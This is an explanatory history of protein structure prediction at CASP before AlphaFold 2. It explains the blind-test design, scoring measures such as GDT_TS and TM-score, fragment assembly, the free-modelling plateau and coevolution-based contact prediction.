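# Protein structure prediction at CASP before AlphaFold 2, 1994 to 2018

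## How CASP tests protein structure predictions and what GDT_TS measures

The Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP) is a blind test of methods that predict a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino-acid sequence. It has taken place every two years since 1994. Research groups receive the sequences of proteins whose structures are not yet public, submit models, and later learn how closely the models match the experimental structures. At the fourteenth round, in 2020, AlphaFold 2, a program from Alphabet's artificial intelligence laboratory DeepMind, reached a median score of 92.4 out of 100. *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, 2021), written by members of that year's assessment team, puts this score in the range of experimental structures. The thirteen rounds up to 2018 are the baseline for judging how large an advance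 that was.

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and each amino acid in the chain is called a residue. Every residue has the same few backbone atoms, which link to those of its neighbours to form the chain. Each also has a side chain, which differs between kinds of amino acid. The side chain attaches to a backbone atom called the alpha-carbon, and the positions of the alpha-carbons alone show roughly how the chain folds. Distances at this scale are measured in ångströms (Å), or ten-billionths of a metre. Neighbouring alpha-carbons are about 3.8 Å apart.

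Related (homologous) proteins descend from a common ancestor and keep substantially the same fold even after their sequences have diverged so much that the resemblance is hard to detect. If a laboratory has already solved the structure of a relative, modellers can therefore use it as a template. Wuyun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Recent Progress of Protein Tertiary Structure Prediction*, divide the procedure into four steps: find a template, align the new sequence with it, copy the parts that align, then build the missing parts and refine the whole. Related sequences are useful even when none of them has a known structure. Lined up so that corresponding positions share a column, they form a multiple sequence alignment (MSA), which shows how each position has varied during evolution.

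### Why the test is blind

In the early 1990s researchers reported rapid progress with simplified physical models of the protein chain and with threading, which checks how well a sequence fits each fold in a library of known folds. The methods did much less well in real use. According to Lupas and colleagues, it became apparent that some of the successes might have been "postdiction", meaning that the predictors already knew the structure. Someone who knows the answer can tune a method towards it without noticing, so postdiction need not involve dishonesty.

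John Moult of the University of Maryland and three co-organisers ran the first round in 1994. In their report on it, *A Large-Scale Experiment to Assess Protein Structure Prediction Methods*, Moult, Pedersen and colleagues (1995) argued that only predictions made without any knowledge of the answer allow an objective judgement. They gathered information on 33 proteins, but some structures were not ready in time and others became public too soon. Thirty-five teams sent in predictions, which covered 24 of the proteins. The organisers warned against reading much into one round, because a single example reveals little about a method and predictors had not known how seriously to take the exercise. Participation grew to 253 groups by the seventh round in 2006.

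### How a round works

CASP depends on experimental laboratories to tell the organisers about unreleased structures they have solved or expect to solve soon. For CASP13, in 2018, 36 groups from 14 countries offered 75 proteins and protein complexes, according to *Target highlights in CASP13*. The organisers released all of them as targets but later cancelled eight, because the structure had not arrived in time for the assessment or relevant information had come out early.

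Leaks of that kind are the main threat to blind testing. For CASP7 the organisers shortened the deadlines, and the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of solved structures, agreed to withhold some new entries for a few weeks. Kryshtafovych, Prlic and colleagues (2007), in *New tools and expanded data analysis capabilities at the protein structure prediction center*, credit these measures with helping to cut such cancellations from eleven in the previous round to four.

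The organisers send each sequence first to servers, which are programs that return a model with no human help. Servers had 48 hours to do this in CASP7 and 72 hours in CASP13. Human groups get about three weeks, and the organisers publish the server models in the meantime, so a human group can start from the best of them. A human group's lead over the servers may therefore come partly from the server models. The distinction between servers and human groups mattered much less by CASP13. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2019) remark in *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* that human input appeared to be rare by then.

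Each group may submit up to five models per target and must name one of them, "model 1", as its best. A group that chooses badly scores lower when only model 1 counts than when the best of the five counts. CASP's charts of progress over the years show higher scores still, because they use the best model that any group submitted for each target. They show what the field could reach collectively, and a biologist who had picked one method in advance would usually have got less accurate models.

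Independent assessors, who see group numbers but no names, then compare the models with the experimental structures. The organisers keep the identities hidden until the assessors have presented their results to one another (Moult, Fidelis and colleagues, 2007, *Critical assessment of methods of protein structure prediction*). Assessors may not compete in the part of the experiment they judge.

A long protein often folds into several compact parts, called domains, which can move relative to one another. Comparing the whole chain tends to match the largest domain and leave the others out of place, even if the model has the right structure for each. CASP assessors therefore divide many targets into such parts, called "evaluation units", and score each separately. In CASP13, 80 targets became 111 units. However, a model can score well on every unit and still have the units in the wrong arrangement.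 Mariani, Biasini and colleagues (2013) write in *lDDT* that the criteria for dividing targets are often subjective.

The assessors also sort the units by difficulty. Template-based modelling (TBM) covers units for which a sequence search finds a usable template, free modelling (FM) covers those for which it finds none, and TBM/FM is for borderline cases. The first round had three classes: comparative modelling for targets with clear relatives of known structure, threading for targets whose relatives were harder to detect, and "ab initio" for prediction without known structures. CASP7 merged the template-based classes into one.

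Free-modelling (FM) targets from different rounds, such as 2002 and 2018, are not necessarily equally difficult. A target can count as FM even if the archive already contains its fold, as long as the match cannot be detected from the sequence. Which targets qualify also changes as search programs improve and the archive grows. In CASP7 the assessors classed a target as FM if they found no template for the domain or if template-free methods had clearly produced the best models, so the category depended partly on the results. *Tertiary structure assessment at CASP15* reports that classification involved considerable manual judgement until the organisers automated it in 2022.

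### The main score

GDT_TS stands for "global distance test, total score". To compute it, a program lays the model over the experimental structure, turning and shifting it as a rigid body, and counts the residues whose alpha-carbons land close to their true positions. It does this for four cutoffs:

GDT_TS = (P1 + P2 + P4 + P8) / 4

P1 is the percentage of the target's residues that fall within 1 Å of their true positions, P2 the percentage within 2 Å, and so on. A model that places 30% of residues within 1 Å, 50% within 2 Å, 70% within 4 Å and 90% within 8 Å has a GDT_TS of (30 + 50 + 70 + 90) / 4 = 60.

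Each of the four percentages uses its own superposition, the one that brings the most residues within that cutoff. Programs can't try every possible superposition, so they search for a good one. *A fully automated benchmarking suite to compare macromolecular complexes* describes the usual approach. The program fits a short stretch of the model to the matching stretch of the real structure, finds all residues within the cutoff, refits using those residues, and repeats until the set stops changing. It repeats this process from many starting stretches and keeps the largest set.

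The first rounds relied on an older measure, the root-mean-square deviation (RMSD). This is the square root of the average squared distance between corresponding atoms:

RMSD = √[(d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²) / n]

RMSD squares each error, so the largest errors contribute most of the total. Suppose 90 residues of a 100-residue model fit exactly and the last 10, a loose tail, are 30 Å off. With the superposition held on the 90 good residues, the RMSD is √(10 × 900 / 100), or about 9.5 Å, which a badly wrong model could also have. GDT_TS is 90, because 90% of the residues pass at every cutoff. A standard RMSD program would shift the whole model to bring the tail closer, which lowers the RMSD somewhat but spoils the fit of the good part. RMSD also doesn't penalise omissions. If the modeller deletes the tail, the RMSD over the remaining residues drops to zero, while GDT_TS stays at 90.

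On a rough scale given by Kryshtafovych and colleagues, a random model has a GDT_TS of 20 to 30, a model with the correct overall fold scores above about 50, and one with many correct atomic details scores above about 75. Lupas and colleagues set the threshold for experimental accuracy at 95, but also describe AlphaFold 2's median of 92.4 as within the experimental range. There is no sharp threshold because two experimental structures of the same protein also differ a little, so about 90 is a reasonable working figure.

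Two models with the same score can be quite different. A score of 50 can come from a model with half its residues within 1 Å of their correct positions and the other half more than 8 Å away, or from one with 10%, 30%, 60% and 100% of its residues within 1, 2, 4 and 8 Å. Zhang and Skolnick (2004), in *Scoring Function for Automated Assessment of Protein Structure Template Quality*, compared unrelated structures among 3,656 proteins from the archive and found that short ones match by chance much better than long ones. A GDT score of 40 can mean a real resemblance in a protein of 400 residues, but it is close to chance in one of 40. Scores in the thirties and forties, which were common for hard targets before 2018, are therefore difficult to interpret without knowing the length of the domain.

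### Two companion scores

GDT_HA, the "high accuracy" version, halves every cutoff:

GDT_HA = (P0.5 + P1 + P2 + P4) / 4

If the model that scored 60 above has 10% of its residues within 0.5 Å, its GDT_HA is (10 + 30 + 50 + 70) / 4 = 40. CASP introduced GDT_HA in 2006 because the best template-based models had become so accurate that GDT_TS missed small improvements between them.

Zhang and Skolnick designed the TM-score to remove the effect of length. It runs from 0 to 1 and has no cutoffs, so each residue counts for less the further it is from its true position:

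TM-score = max { (1/L) × Σ 1 / [1 + (dᵢ/d₀)²] }

d₀ = 1.24 × ∛(L − 15) − 1.8

Here L is the number of residues in the experimental structure, dᵢ is the error at residue i in ångströms, and "max" means the best value over all superpositions. A residue that is off by d₀ counts half as much as one with no error. d₀ increases with protein length, from 2.3 Å at 50 residues to 6.4 Å at 300, which keeps the average score for unrelated structures near 0.17 at any length. The model with the loose tail scores 0.90.

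In *How significant is a protein structure similarity with TM-score = 0.5?*, Xu and Zhang (2010) made some 71 million random comparisons among unrelated proteins of 80 to 200 residues. They estimated that a TM-score of 0.5 would occur about once in 1.8 million such comparisons. In two databases that classify proteins by fold, they found that most pairs scoring above 0.5 shared a fold and most pairs below it did not, so 0.5 became a convenient threshold for judging whether a model has the right overall shape.

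### What the scores leave out

GDT_TS uses one atom per residue, so a model could score 100 with every side chain pointing the wrong way, although side chains do much of a protein's chemical work. The score also gives no extra weight to the residues that matter most. An enzyme's active site, where the reaction happens, may involve ten residues out of 300, and misplacing all ten lowers the score by about three points. Many proteins work only as assemblies of several chains, and a score for a single chain does not measure how they fit together. CASP judges assemblies in a separate category.

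Moult and colleagues held that numerical scores alone cannot generally determine whether a model is useful. Randy Read, a CASP7 assessor, tested usefulness by checking whether models were good enough to help crystallographers solve a structure from their X-ray data. The free-modelling assessors of that round used GDT_TS to shortlist models and then ranked them by eye. For CASP13, the organisers asked the laboratories what biological questions had led them to study each protein, so that assessors could judge whether the models answered those questions, according to the Protein Structure Prediction Center's *CASP13* page.

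Expectations have risen much since the first round, when the organisers were ready to count any significant likeness between an ab initio prediction and the real structure as a success. In *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, an overview of the 2024 round, Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2026) recall that early assessments focused on whether the methods were useful at all, whereas recent ones focus mostly on how close the field is to doing without experiments. For single chains, they think experimental error now probably limits further gains on most targets.

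GDT_TS was introduced after CASP began. Lupas and colleagues date it to CASP3, in 1998. Mariani and colleagues say CASP4, but Xu and Zhang trace the score to a 1999 paper, which fits the earlier date. Any GDT_TS figure for 1994 or 1996 is therefore a later calculation on old models. In 2019 the Protein Structure Prediction Center, which keeps CASP's data, recalculated the results of CASP1 to CASP9 with new or updated comparison programs, so its current figures may not exactly match those in the original papers. On CASP15 models, OpenStructure's GDT, a simpler implementation of the score, was within 2 points of the official values in 96.5% of cases and differed by at most 7.39 points, according to its documentation. A gap of a point or two between figures from different sources may come from the software alone.

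## Free-modelling results from 1994 to 2016

The 35 groups in CASP1 submitted more than 100 predictions, according to the Protein Structure Prediction Center. Lupas and colleagues describe the models for targets without a template as essentially random. Templates helped, but predictors often missed the right one or aligned the target with it incorrectly. Some tried energy minimisation, which moves atoms to lower a computed physical energy, but this seemed only to make the errors worse. It was hard to build a model closer to the real structure than the template was.

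Predictions for hard targets were a little better at CASP2, in 1996, and an assessor joked that "failure can no longer be guaranteed". The *New York Times* headlined its report "Proteins 1, Computer 0", and one of the organisers told the newspaper that the results were encouraging but a very long way from being useful.

From CASP3 to CASP5 (1998 to 2002), accuracy rose mainly on targets of medium difficulty, and Lupas and colleagues credit better search programs such as PSI-BLAST. An ordinary search compares one sequence with another. PSI-BLAST first collects a protein's close relatives and tallies which amino acids occur at each position. It then searches with that tally, adds what it finds, and repeats. This finds distant relatives, and so possible templates, that a direct comparison misses. Better searching did little for proteins that had no template to find, and for those the leading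 method of the period was fragment assembly.

### How fragment assembly works

Kim Simons, David Baker and colleagues at the University of Washington described the method in 1997, and it became the core of their program Rosetta. It relies on the fact that a short stretch of protein chain takes up only a limited range of shapes, which recur in proteins with quite different overall folds. The archive of solved structures can therefore supply the pieces even when it holds no template for the whole. The program works as follows:

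1. It divides the target sequence into short overlapping windows, typically of nine residues. For each window it searches known structures for stretches with a similar sequence, and keeps a list of their backbone shapes.
2. It starts from a fully stretched-out chain.
3. It picks a window at random, picks one shape from that window's list, and bends the chain to match. Everything beyond the window swings round with it.
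4. It computes an energy score for the new shape. The score favours compact chains with water-avoiding residues on the inside, favours pairs of residues that often sit together in known structures, and penalises overlaps.
5. If the score has gone down, it keeps the change. If the score has gone up by an amount ΔE, it keeps the change with probability exp(−ΔE/T).
6. It repeats steps 3 to 5 thousands of times while gradually lowering T.

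T is a setting called the temperature. With T = 2, the program accepts a move that worsens the score by 2 about 37% of the time, and one that worsens it by 6 about 5% of the time. Once T has dropped to 0.5, it accepts a move that worsens the score by 2 only about 2% of the time. A program that accepted only improvements would get stuck when the chain collapsed into the wrong compact shape, because the chain usually has to open up, which worsens the score, before it can reach a better shape.

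Each run ends in a different structure, so modellers carry out thousands of runs and look for shapes that come up repeatedly.

The number of combinations grows exponentially with length. If each window has 25 candidate shapes, a protein of 90 residues, or ten windows laid end to end, has 25¹⁰, or about 10¹⁴, combinations. A protein of 270 residues has thirty windows and about 10⁴² combinations. The energy score steers the search, so the program needn't visit them all, but thousands of runs sample a far smaller share of the combinations for the larger protein. Errors also add up along the chain. An error of 5° in one bond angle shifts an atom 40 Å away by about 3.5 Å.

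Another problem is that fragments contain information only about local shape. To predict how distant parts of the chain pack together, the method relies on the score, which is approximate, and a large protein has many wrong arrangements that score about as well as the right one. The 1997 tests fit this explanation, because a helix forms between residues a few places apart, whereas a beta sheet can join strands from opposite ends of the chain. Simons and colleagues often obtained roughly correct structures for small proteins made of helices, but for small proteins containing beta sheets they reported only that the results were better than random.

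Fragment assembly takes its pieces from solved structures and much of its score from statistics on them. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021* describes the winning methods of these years as typically physics-based, which is misleading for fragment assembly.

The method did produce some very accurate blind predictions. At CASP6 in 2004, Baker's laboratory predicted the structure of target T0281, a protein of about 70 residues, with an RMSD of about 1.6 Å.

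### The plateau, and the rise at CASP11 and CASP12

Such successes remained isolated. Moult, Fidelis and colleagues wrote in *Critical assessment of methods of protein structure prediction—Round VII* (2007), their overview of the 2006 round, that the template-free methods which had caused excitement since CASP4 seemed to have "run out of steam for the moment". The round again produced several very impressive models of small targets, but no detectable overall advance.

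Free-modelling results were still patchy in 2010, as the CASP9 assessors' choice of best model shows. Their slides, the Protein Structure Prediction Center's *CASP9 FM*, report that a server's model of target T0581 had a GDT score 44% better than that of the best template, and that no other group got the structure right. The server submitted this excellent structure as its model 4, so it had not ranked it first.

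Lupas and colleagues date the standstill from CASP5 to CASP12, more than a decade. The first break came at CASP11, in 2014, but on only two targets. Moult, Fidelis and colleagues (2018) report in *Critical assessment of methods of protein structure prediction (CASP)—Round XII* that new methods accurately modelled both, which were relatively large proteins without templates.

CASP12, in 2016, had 32 free-modelling targets longer than 100 residues. For half of them, at least one group submitted a model with a GDT_TS above 50, roughly the level at which the overall fold is right. Models that good had almost never appeared for proteins of that size, though they were already familiar for shorter ones. Moult and colleagues attribute the success on shorter proteins mainly to fragment assembly, and the improvement on longer ones to better coevolution-based prediction of which residues touch.

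Not every group improved. On one CASP12 target, the organisers picked out a model with a GDT_TS of 80, but 20 server models of the same protein averaged 39.

### Three different "CASP trends"

At least three series of scores circulate as the record of progress at CASP, and they measure different things.

For each round, the organisers plot the GDT_TS of each target's best model against the target's difficulty and fit a smooth curve. The curves cover all targets, including those with good templates. According to Kryshtafovych and colleagues, the older curves start at about 90 for the easiest targets and drop sharply towards the hardest.

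In *Assessment of FM and FM/TBM modeling in CASP13*, the free-modelling assessors Abriata and Dal Peraro summarise each round by the median GDT_TS of the best models for free-modelling targets, excluding borderline targets. Their chart goes back to 1994.

The third series, the one most readers outside the field have seen, comes from DeepMind's *AlphaFold* (2020), the company's announcement of AlphaFold 2. It shows the best team's median score on free-modelling targets in each round from 2006 onwards, using the best of the team's five models for each target.

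| Series | Whose models | Which targets | Rounds | Value for 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers' curves | Best from any group, target by target | All, arranged by difficulty | From 1994 | About 40 for hard targets, read off the chart by Lupas and colleagues |
| Abriata and Dal Peraro | Best models for each target | Free modelling only | From 1994 | Chart only |
| DeepMind | One team per round, best of five | Free modelling only | From 2006 | About 40, according to AIhub |

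DeepMind's chart has no printed values for 2006 to 2016, and neither does the AI Index's redrawn version. Our World in Data (2022) offers the series as a downloadable table, but it obtained the numbers by running the AI Index chart through WebPlotDigitizer, a program that converts positions in an image into values. Any decimals in the table are therefore estimates from bar heights, not CASP results. The only printed figure for these years is "around 40" for 2016, in AIhub's *AlphaFold advances protein folding research* (2020).

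The two values of about 40 in the table measure different quantities, and their match is a coincidence. If half of the 32 longer targets in the CASP12 overview had a best model above 50, the median for the field's best models on those targets was about 50, some ten points higher than the median for the best single team. The two sets of targets may not be identical, but much of the difference probably comes from choosing the best model for each protein, whichever team made it.

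DeepMind's series also begins in 2006, after the early improvement had ended. The organisers' curves show rapid gains in the first few rounds, from a very low start. Someone who has seen only DeepMind's bars could easily conclude that the field made no progress before deep learning.

### Can one round be compared with another?

Every round uses new proteins, so a change in the average score may reflect the targets as much as the methods. The plateau years also had very few free-modelling targets. CASP8 had 13 among its 164 domains, according to *Incorporation of Local Structural Preference Potential Improves Fold Recognition*, and *Automatic Prediction of Protein 3D Structures by Probabilistic Multi-template Homology Modeling* gives 26 for CASP9 and 15 for CASP10. If scores on hard targets have a standard deviation of 15 points, which is a plausible guess, the median of 13 targets has a standard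 error of about 5 points, and the difference between two rounds of that size has one of about 7. A change of ten points from one round to the next could therefore be chance, and progress of a point or two per round would be too small to detect.

The free-modelling category also loses its easier targets over time as its boundary shifts. Suppose the best models for seven free-modelling targets score 20, 25, 30, 35, 40, 45 and 50, with a median of 35. If a new search program finds templates for the top two, the median of the remaining five is 30, although no model has become worse. Flat free-modelling scores are therefore compatible with some real improvement. However, a larger archive of known structures pushes scores up, because it supplies better fragments and more distantly similar folds to copy.

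In their report on CASP10, Moult, Fidelis and colleagues (2014) noted that the targets had changed, with more irregular structures, more proteins with several domains or subunits, and fewer standard versions of known folds. *Evaluation of template‐based modeling in CASP13* adds that targets have tended to be substantially larger since CASP11. It also notes that assessors dividing a protein into units may keep two segments together if some group has placed them correctly relative to each other. Better predictions can therefore lead to larger and harder units, which hides part of the improvement.

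Taking the best model from any group also creates a bias, because the best score tends to rise with the number of attempts. If scores on a target were independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of 35 groups, as at CASP1, would score about 21 points above the average, and the best of 253, as at CASP7, about 28 points above. Real groups use similar methods and often start from the same server models, so the true effect must be smaller. This bias can't explain the rise at CASP12, because the number of methods fell from 207 in the previous round to 188.

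Organisers try to correct for difficulty by measuring how much known structures could have helped in predicting each target. *Assessing the utility of CASP14 models for molecular replacement* describes the traditional scale. Analysts find each target's closest relative of known structure, then rank the targets by how much of the chain this relative covers and, separately, by how similar its sequence is. The average of the two ranks is the target's difficulty. Analysts can then compare the curves at the same difficulty, so that a round with many easy targets gains no advantage.

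On this scale, Kryshtafovych and colleagues found only very small differences in the average difficulty of free-modelling targets between CASP11, CASP12 and CASP13. This is good evidence that the rise in 2016 was not due to targets that were easier by this measure. But the scale does not include a protein's length or the number of related sequences known for it. Genome sequencing was adding sequences quickly, and the CASP12 models were much more accurate for proteins with many known related sequences. Some of the gain in 2016 may therefore have come from larger sequence databases as well as better methods, and the adjustment would not account for this.

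The assessors' paper *Evaluation of predictions in the CASP10 model refinement category* says that difficulty "has always proven hard to quantify", even for targets with templates.

A more recent way to control for target difficulty is to run one nearly unchanged program on the targets of both rounds. *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* did this with ColabFold, a public program built on AlphaFold 2. Between CASP15 and CASP16, the highest average GDT_HA among the participants rose from 71.6 to 77.4, but ColabFold's average rose more, from 64.7 to 72.2, so the leader's margin over it shrank from 6.9 points to 5.2. The scores probably rose because the later targets were easier. The published trend charts for 1994 to 2016 include no such control.

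### Did progress really stop?

The organisers have never quite accepted that it did. In the CASP10 report they wrote that, after allowing for the changing targets, they continued to see "steady progress" in overall accuracy. Much of this came from parts of a protein that the main template does not cover. They measure it by counting the residues in these regions whose alpha-carbons lie within 3.8 Å of the correct position, using the best models for template-based targets. By this measure they found modest improvement between CASP5 and CASP12.

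They had also long hoped for models that beat the best single template, and by CASP7 a majority of the best models did, usually by a small margin. The number that beat it by more than about 10% in GDT_TS rose from none at CASP5 to four at CASP6 and seven at CASP7. Some of the increase came from CASP7's unusually large set of targets, but Moult and colleagues report that the fraction rose as well. From CASP1 to CASP7, the quality of typical mid-range template models roughly doubled.

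These gains are real but consistent with a plateau in free modelling, because they came from proteins for which modellers already had most of the structure. Building a missing region from scratch is a small version of the free-modelling problem, so progress there is relevant, but the organisers say that some of it came from finding a second template that covered the gap. In 2007, they could detect no advance for whole proteins without a template. Free modelling may have improved slowly between 2002 and 2014, since small samples and the loss of easier targets could have hidden slow progress. A large improvement is unlikely, because accurate models of free-modelling targets above 100 residues were still almost unknown in 2014.

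Accounts of CASP12 also differ. In their overview of that round, the organisers called the improvement in template-free models dramatic, and Abriata and Dal Peraro counted it as the first of two "huge transformations" in a row. A year later, Kryshtafovych and colleagues wrote that most recent rounds before CASP13 had shown very limited overall improvement. Both descriptions can be right, because the later one refers to the curves for all targets, most of which had templates and little room to improve, while the earlier one refers only to free modelling. Even in free modelling, the improvement in 2016 was uneven, and the accurate models were mostly of proteins with many known relatives.

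## Predicting contacts from related sequences

The groups that modelled large proteins accurately at CASP11 and CASP12 began by predicting which residues touch. CASP counts two residues as a contact if their beta-carbons, the first carbon atoms of their side chains, lie within 8 Å of each other. For glycine, which has no beta-carbon, it uses the alpha-carbon. A contact between residues 10 and 80 means that the chain loops back on itself, which rules out most of the shapes it could take. Enough contacts between residues far apart in the chain determine the overall fold, and they provide the long-distance information that fragment assembly lacked.

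The predictions come from coevolution, the tendency of touching residues to change together. *Protein tertiary structure modeling driven by deep learning and contact distance prediction* (Hou, Wu and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which one of two touching residues becomes positively charged and the other must become negative to keep the contact. In real protein families the second change does not always follow, because a protein can often tolerate the first. Over thousands of related sequences, however, the tendency produces a correlation between the two residues' columns in the alignment.

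*Comparing co-evolution methods and their application to template-free protein structure prediction* credits Göbel and colleagues with introducing the prediction of contacts from related sequences in 1994. For almost two decades, more than 80% of the predicted contacts were typically wrong, according to *New encouraging developments in contact prediction* (Monastyrskyy, D'Andrea and colleagues, 2015).

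### Why correlated residues often do not touch

Early methods examined one pair of columns at a time, so they could not distinguish direct correlations from indirect ones. Suppose residue A touches B and B touches C, but A and C are far apart. Each position holds a large or a small amino acid, equally often, and a large one fits best against a small one. If A and B have opposite sizes in 80% of the family's sequences and the same size in 20%, their correlation has a magnitude of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The same is true of B and C.

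A and C then have the same size in 68% of the sequences, 64% where both pairs fit and 4% where neither does. Their correlation is 0.68 − 0.32 = 0.36, or 0.6 × 0.6, although they do not touch. A ranking by plain correlation would put them above any touching pair with a correlation of only 0.3.

The partial correlation between A and C measures what remains when B is held constant:

r(AC given B) = (r_AC − r_AB × r_BC) / √[(1 − r_AB²)(1 − r_BC²)] = (0.36 − 0.36) / 0.64 = 0

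With C held constant, the same calculation gives 0.51 for A and B, so the real contact is still detected. In an actual protein, nobody knows in advance which residue links the other two, and there may be several, so a method has to consider all positions at once.

Pearce and Zhang (2021), in *Toward the solution of the protein structure prediction problem*, add that small sequence databases and crude alignment tools limited the early methods.

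### A statistical model of the whole family

The methods that replaced them fit one model to the entire alignment:

P(a₁ … a_L) = (1/Z) exp[ Σᵢ hᵢ(aᵢ) + Σᵢ<ⱼ Jᵢⱼ(aᵢ, aⱼ) ]

P is the probability of finding the sequence a₁ … a_L in the family. The value hᵢ(a) is high if position i tends to have amino acid a regardless of what is at the other positions. The coupling Jᵢⱼ(a, b) is high if a at position i and b at position j occur together more often than the rest of the model predicts. Z is the sum of the exponential over every possible sequence, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Physicists call this a Potts model, and fitting it to an alignment is called direct coupling analysis.

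In the example with three residues, every h is zero because both sizes are equally common. For A and B, J is 0.69 for the two combinations that fit and −0.69 for the two that don't. A combination that fits is therefore exp(0.69 + 0.69), or about 4, times as likely as one that doesn't, which gives the 80% and 20%. B and C have the same couplings. Every J between A and C is zero, because their couplings to B already account for their correlation of 0.36.

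To rank pairs, a program reduces each table of couplings to a single score, commonly the square root of the sum of the squared J values. The score is about 1.4 for A and B, 1.4 for B and C, and zero for A and C. The program predicts that the pairs with the highest scores are in contact. In practice, it first centres each table around zero, and it usually lowers the scores of pairs that include a position that seems coupled to everything.

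Fitting the model exactly is impossible for a real protein. An alignment has 21 symbols, the 20 amino acids and a gap, so for 100 residues Z is a sum over 21¹⁰⁰, or about 10¹³², sequences. Weigt and colleagues used an approximation called message passing in 2009, and Morcos and colleagues used a mean-field approximation in 2011. PSICOV, which Jones and colleagues published in 2012, uses the inverse of the table of correlations between columns. In the three-residue example, the inverse has an entry of −0.94 for A and B and zero for A and C. Later programs such as CCMpred and GREMLIN predict the amino acid at each position from all the others, so they compare only 21 possibilities at a time.

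The model also needs a lot of data because it has many couplings to estimate. A protein of 100 residues has 4,950 pairs of positions and 441 couplings for each pair, or about 2.2 million couplings in all. Kryshtafovych and colleagues put the minimum at several hundred suitable sequences.

Near-identical sequences add little information, so researchers count effective sequences (Neff), counting each group of near copies as roughly one. If 900 of 1,000 sequences are near copies of one another and the other 100 all differ, Neff is about 101. Alignment depth is Neff divided by the protein's length (Neff/L). Depths from different papers are only roughly comparable because researchers have no agreed definition of a near copy. The CASP13 organisers set the cutoff at 90% identical residues, while *Accurate De Novo Prediction of Protein Contact Map by Ultra-Deep Learning Model* (Wang, Sun and colleagues,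 2017) set it at 70%.

### Tests on known structures

CASP usually scores contact predictions on long-range contacts, those between residues at least 24 positions apart in the sequence, because these are the most useful for building a structure. Each group ranks its predictions by confidence. The assessors take the top L/5, where L is the length of the domain (20 predictions for a domain of 100 residues), and calculate the precision, which is the percentage that are real contacts.

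The developers of the global models first tested them on proteins whose structures were already known. Marks and colleagues tried their program EVfold on 15 soluble proteins in 2011. *Molecular replacement*, a review for crystallographers, describes the method as successful on proteins of 50 to 260 residues. Jones and colleagues tested PSICOV on 150 protein families. Wang and colleagues later ran these programs and others on the same 150 families, and on 105 proteins from CASP11:

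| Program | Precision on the 150 families | Precision on 105 CASP11 proteins |
|---|---|---|
| EVfold | 68% | 33% |
| PSICOV | 70% | 33% |
| CCMpred | 76% | 39% |
| MetaPSICOV | 87% | 54% |
| Wang and colleagues' network | 96% | 77% |

All the figures are for the top L/5 long-range contacts. MetaPSICOV feeds the output of several coevolution programs into a small neural network. Every program did much worse on the CASP11 proteins than on the 150 families, because many of the families have a large number of known sequences. PSICOV was right about 70% of the time on the families but only a third of the time on the CASP proteins, so a developer who tested only on the families could have overestimated its accuracy.

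### Blind results from CASP9 to CASP13

The blind results were lower still, because they covered only free-modelling domains. At CASP11 the best group, CONSIP2, used MetaPSICOV and reached 27%, half the program's score in Wang and colleagues' test. The 105 proteins in that test were easier, and templates alone gave models with roughly the right fold for 44 of them.

| Round | Precision of the best group | Correct contacts out of 20, for L = 100 |
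|---|---|---|
| CASP9 (2010) | 21% | About 4 |
| CASP10 (2012) | 20% | 4 |
| CASP11 (2014) | 27% | About 5 |
| CASP12 (2016) | 47% | About 9 |
| CASP13 (2018) | 70% | 14 |

The values had long been at 20% or slightly above, and they stayed there in CASP9 and CASP10. At 20%, four predictions in five are wrong, but this is still far better than guessing, since fewer than 2% of all residue pairs are in contact. Pearce and Zhang give 74.4% for CASP13, probably a different figure because their analysis includes borderline targets (TBM/FM) as well as free-modelling ones.

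The new statistical methods had been published by 2012 but had no noticeable effect on CASP10. *Accurate contact predictions using covariation techniques and machine learning* gives two reasons. The best contact predictors at CASP10 relied on machine learning and did not yet use the new statistics. Also, a family with enough sequences for coevolution analysis usually includes a protein of known structure, so its members count as template-based targets. The free-modelling targets therefore had mostly shallow alignments, which were the least suitable for these methods.

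Better methods and larger databases could both explain the rise after 2012. Kryshtafovych and colleagues regard the proper treatment of indirect correlations as the key algorithmic advance. Couteiral (2026) notes in *Coevolution took us here, but it's not enough* that some researchers credit most of the decade's gains to the growth of sequence databases.

Monastyrskyy and colleagues compared the best group in each round from CASP9 to CASP11 with SAM-T08, a server whose method had not changed since 2008. This comparison provides a control that the charts of three-dimensional accuracy lack. The best group's precision was 1.06 times the server's at CASP9, 1.30 times at CASP10 and 2.01 times at CASP11. These ratios imply that the server's precision fell from about 20% to 13%. The targets had therefore probably become harder, and the best group's rise from 21% to 27% probably understates the improvement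 in methods. The control is imperfect because an old server may be unable to exploit extra sequences.

CONSIP2's precision varied widely across the 40 domains at CASP11. It was above 40% on 11 domains but below 20% on half of the 40. Its most confident prediction for a domain was right only 49% of the time. Precision rose with alignment depth, and a line fitted to the results went from about 17% for the shallowest alignments to 47% for the deepest. Precision was 40% or more on four domains with fewer than 200 related sequences, but CONSIP2 had used templates for two of them.

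The large jump at CASP12 came from more than one group. *Assessment of contact predictions in CASP12* (Schaarschmidt, Monastyrskyy and colleagues, 2017) compared 34 groups on 38 free-modelling domains. An improved version of MetaPSICOV reached 43%, close to the leader's 47%. However, its developers, Buchan and Jones (2017), warn in *Improved protein contact predictions with the MetaPSICOV2 server in CASP12* that limitations in the assessment may have inflated its score.

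### How contacts guided Rosetta at CASP11

The clearest early demonstration that predicted contacts could determine a fold came at CASP11 with target T0806, a protein of 256 residues. Baker's laboratory modelled it with an accuracy that Monastyrskyy and colleagues had never seen for a template-free target of that size. Moult and colleagues called this the most exciting result of the round. At CASP6, the laboratory had modelled T0281, a protein about a quarter as long, without predicted contacts.

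*Large-scale determination of previously unsolved protein structures using evolutionary information* describes the procedure:

1. GREMLIN analysed the alignment and scored how strongly each pair of residues was coupled.
2. The modellers turned the strongest couplings into distance restraints, which worsen Rosetta's energy score when the two residues are too far apart. A stronger coupling gave a stronger restraint.
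3. Rosetta first applied only the restraints between residues close together in the sequence. It then added those between residues further and further apart.
4. After finding a rough fold, it refined the structure with a more detailed energy score that included all the atoms.

The order in which restraints are applied matters because Rosetta moves the chain by changing its backbone angles. If restraints bring two distant parts of the chain together early, almost any later move pulls them apart, which slows the search.

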